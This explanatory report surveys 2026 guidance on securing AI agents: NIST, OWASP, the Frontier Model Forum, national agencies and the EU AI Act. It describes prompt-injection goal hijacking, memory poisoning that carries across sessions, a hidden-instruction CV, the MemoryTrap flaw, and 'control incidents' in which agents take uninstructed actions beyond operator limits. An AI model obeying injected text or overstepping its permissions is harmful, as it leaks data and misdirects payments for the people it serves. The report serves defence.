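NIST has several projects on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to produce voluntary guidelines and support industry-led standards. A separate project covers identity, meaning how an agent proves what it is and on whose behalf it acts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) opened that project in February with a request for comments. NIST's *Back to the Future* followed in August with a list of bad habits, including giving an agent the user's own password, using keys that never expire and asking a person to approve too much.

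In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

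A separate identity wouldn't stop a hijacked office agent from forwarding an invoice, because the agent could still log in. But the mail server's records would show that the agent, not the user, sent the invoice, and the owner could cut off the agent without locking out the user.

OWASP (2025) published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The first entry is goal hijacking, in which malicious content changes an agent's objectives, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The sixth is memory and context poisoning.

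The table compares what the three bodies ask for. NIST's advice on networks comes from guidance for training and evaluating agents, which it issued with two other US agencies in October 2026.

| | Frontier Model Forum | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Only the tools and data a task needs, sometimes granted for a single use | Narrow, short-lived credentials for each agent, with access decided separately from what the agent tries to do | No more autonomy than a safe, bounded task needs |
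| Memory | A warning about poisoning, but no rule on what an agent may save | Records of where prompts and data came from, as a topic for the identity project | As much scrutiny as credentials receive |
| Networks | Sandboxes, and limits on files and outgoing traffic | Single-use machines and strict allow-lists, with traffic passing through a monitored gateway | Isolation for code that agents write or run |
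| Monitoring | Watching for unusual behaviour, with audit logs where appropriate | A record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter | Checks on each read from and write to memory, in a tool that OWASP offers |

OWASP's rule on permissions, "least agency", goes further than least privilege. As Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* explains, it limits how much an agent does on its own as well as what it can reach. For example, an office agent might need access to the payment tool, but the owner could let it pay only invoices that the user has mentioned.

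The Frontier Model Forum proposes a different rule for riskier uses: deny the agent at least one part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak data. The office agent has all three, so its owner could let it read email only from trusted senders, narrow its access to the inbox or let it write only to approved recipients. The last option would probably interfere least with paying invoices.

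Memory can defeat this rule if the owner applies it to each session separately. The office agent could save the false preference in a session where it can't send anything, then act on it in a later session where it reads no outside content. Each session lacks one part of the trifecta, but the agent still sends the invoice out. To prevent this, the owner would have to count any memory derived from untrusted content as exposure to that content.

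#### Guidance from national agencies

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* quotes the agencies' advice to limit an agent's access to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". The agencies also warn that when an agent with too many permissions acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The office agent's owner would face this problem if the agent used the owner's account.

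The NCSC was one of the six. In his own post, David C recommends a stricter rule, that when a model reads something from another party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. It is close to Biba's low-water-mark rule and has the same drawback. An agent that had just read Northgate's invoice would no longer have the privileges to pay it.

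He also advises logging enough to notice attackers early. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always reword the injection.

#### How much the agreement is worth

All these bodies recommend least privilege, limits outside the model, and logs. They also agree that human approval isn't enough on its own. NIST compares careless approval of agents' requests to an existing attack in which criminals send login prompts to a user's phone until the user accepts one. It also points out that agents can ask their users for information, possibly including passwords. The Frontier Model Forum worries that some approval steps create only "the illusion of oversight".

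This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the documents draw on many of the same sources. The Frontier Model Forum cites the NCSC's post, the OWASP list, Willison, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and the Gray Swan competition. David C also cites Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, as well as the original CaMeL paper. NIST's principles reflect more than 600 responses to its February paper. If the shared sources are wrong about something, the guidance could easily repeat the mistake.

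Guidance can also overstate results. Under CaMeL, a false amount on an invoice can still change a payment, and the labels that record where data came from are sometimes wrong. Yet the Frontier Model Forum writes that untrusted data can't silently hijack commands under CaMeL, because the system can always identify the source of each piece of data.

Least privilege has better support because the evidence for it doesn't depend on these documents. The seL4 proofs and the attacks on the HACMS helicopter show that strict separation can contain a compromised component. The experiments on permission rules show that narrower permissions block some attacks on agents.

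### When an agent has already misbehaved

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while agents are being trained or evaluated. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices are voluntary. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The text uses "super intelligence" where earlier documents use "AI", because a recent executive order requires US agencies to use the new term.

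The practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection or a planted backdoor don't count as control incidents, because an attacker's instructions are still instructions.

An attack on a company's agent can still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so some existing guidance does apply to hijacking. But it is hard to tell an attack from another kind of failure when it happens. If the office agent sends an invoice to an outsider, its owner may not know whether the cause was a stranger's email, an old memory or the model's own mistake. In every case, the owner should stop the agent and preserve the evidence before working out the cause.

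TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out another gap in the practices. They recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. The piece recommends relying on logs kept by the systems that receive the agent's requests. For the office agent, that means trusting the bank's record of payments over the agent's own report. Mitiga has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the advice makes sense because a hijacked agent can't rewrite the bank's records.

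### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, so an agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that filters job applications generally would. David C's example of prompt injection is a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

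The article's cybersecurity duty is broad. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. This is close to a definition of hijacking, and it would cover the hidden text in the CV. The article then lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate:

- Data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
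- Model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- Inputs designed to make the model err
- Attacks on confidentiality
- Flaws in the model

Memory isn't on the list. A false note in an agent's memory isn't obviously part of a "training data set", particularly if the weights never change. The general duty to resist outsiders should still cover it, but a provider who worked only from the list could overlook memory.

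#### The rule on feedback loops

Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. If the recruiter's system learns from its own past decisions and has wrongly rejected graduates of one college, it might treat those rejections as evidence that such graduates are unsuitable.

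This rule concerns errors that a system feeds back to itself. Hijacking starts with an outsider, but it can produce such errors if an attacker plants one false lesson that the system then reinforces through its own decisions. A provider could deal with ordinary bias in the loop and still let an outsider's text into memory, so protection against that has to come from the cybersecurity duty.

#### Dates and technical standards

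These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 15 doesn't define an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or specify how many attempts a tester should make or whether the attacks should be adaptive. These choices can decide whether a system passes, because attackers succeed more often when they have more attempts or can adapt.

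European technical standards are meant to supply much of this detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In practice, the law can therefore be only as strict as the standards and their enforcement. If a standard accepted tests against a fixed set of old attacks, systems that a determined attacker could hijack would still pass.

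### What companies do in practice

Much less is known about whether companies follow this advice. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a February 2026 academic survey by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, collected information about the design and safety of 30 deployed agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. Most developers shared little about safety or evaluations. A developer may have safeguards that it hasn't described, so the survey measures disclosure better than security.

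The available figures on controls inside companies come from Kiteworks, which sells data security products. Its 2026 analysis, as reported by Zuplo, another vendor, found that 63% of organisations couldn't enforce limits on what their agents were used for, 60% couldn't quickly stop a misbehaving agent and 55% couldn't isolate AI systems from the wider network. Zuplo doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions. The figures make it plausible that many companies lack basic controls, but they don't support a precise estimate.

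Better monitoring of deployed systems would help, but experts are still working out how to do it. NIST held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after release. Its March report (NIST, 2026) records repeated calls for more guidance, including on field studies and incident tracking.

### Changes a system makes to itself

The documents are least specific about what a system may learn. The Frontier Model Forum recommends human confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but doesn't say whether saving a preference counts as such an action. It also warns that an agent can carry a false premise forward long after the original source is gone. The defences it discusses alongside this warning are mostly meant to detect or mark malicious text before the agent acts on it.

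In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of its entry on memory poisoning describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that researchers at Cisco demonstrated in Claude Code. A developer opened a project, and the agent suggested installing some missing software. The developer approved only the installation, but malicious content in the software then reached the agent's memory and its hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as the agent works. From there, it could influence the agent's behavior in other projects, even after a restart.

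To fix the attack path that Cisco found, Anthropic removed saved user memories from the system prompt, where the model had given them high authority. The co-lead, who works at Cisco, argues that companies should scrutinize memory, hooks and settings as closely as they already scrutinize credentials.

The more detailed advice on memory consists of separate measures, each with limits:

- Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes OWASP's open-source tool, which screens what an agent saves and retrieves. It keeps digital fingerprints of entries that should never change, which should reliably expose tampering with them. For new entries, it relies on detectors, and earlier experiments found that such detectors often miss false statements that look ordinary.
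- PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's page on the OWASP entry, recommends separating memories by user, scoring their sources and letting unverified entries lose influence over time. Expiry would limit the damage from a single malicious email, but an attacker could send another, or the hijacked agent could write the note again.
- RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or deleting memory that the agent no longer needs. Deletion removes old poison along with everything else. Encryption protects secrets, but a false note is just as harmful once the agent has decrypted it.

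None of these measures specifies who should approve a new skill, what tests it must pass or how long the owner should keep the previous version. The EU AI Act goes a little further on changes to high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that come from learning after release don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This rule gives providers a reason to set limits on learning before release, but it includes no method for detecting a poisoned lesson that appears to fall within those limits.

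NIST may provide more detail as it adapts its catalogue of security controls to AI. It lists model weights and configuration settings among the components it will cover, and it has separate use cases for single agents and groups of agents. According to NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), the volume on agents will be the last of five, and NIST plans to finalise the series in 2027.
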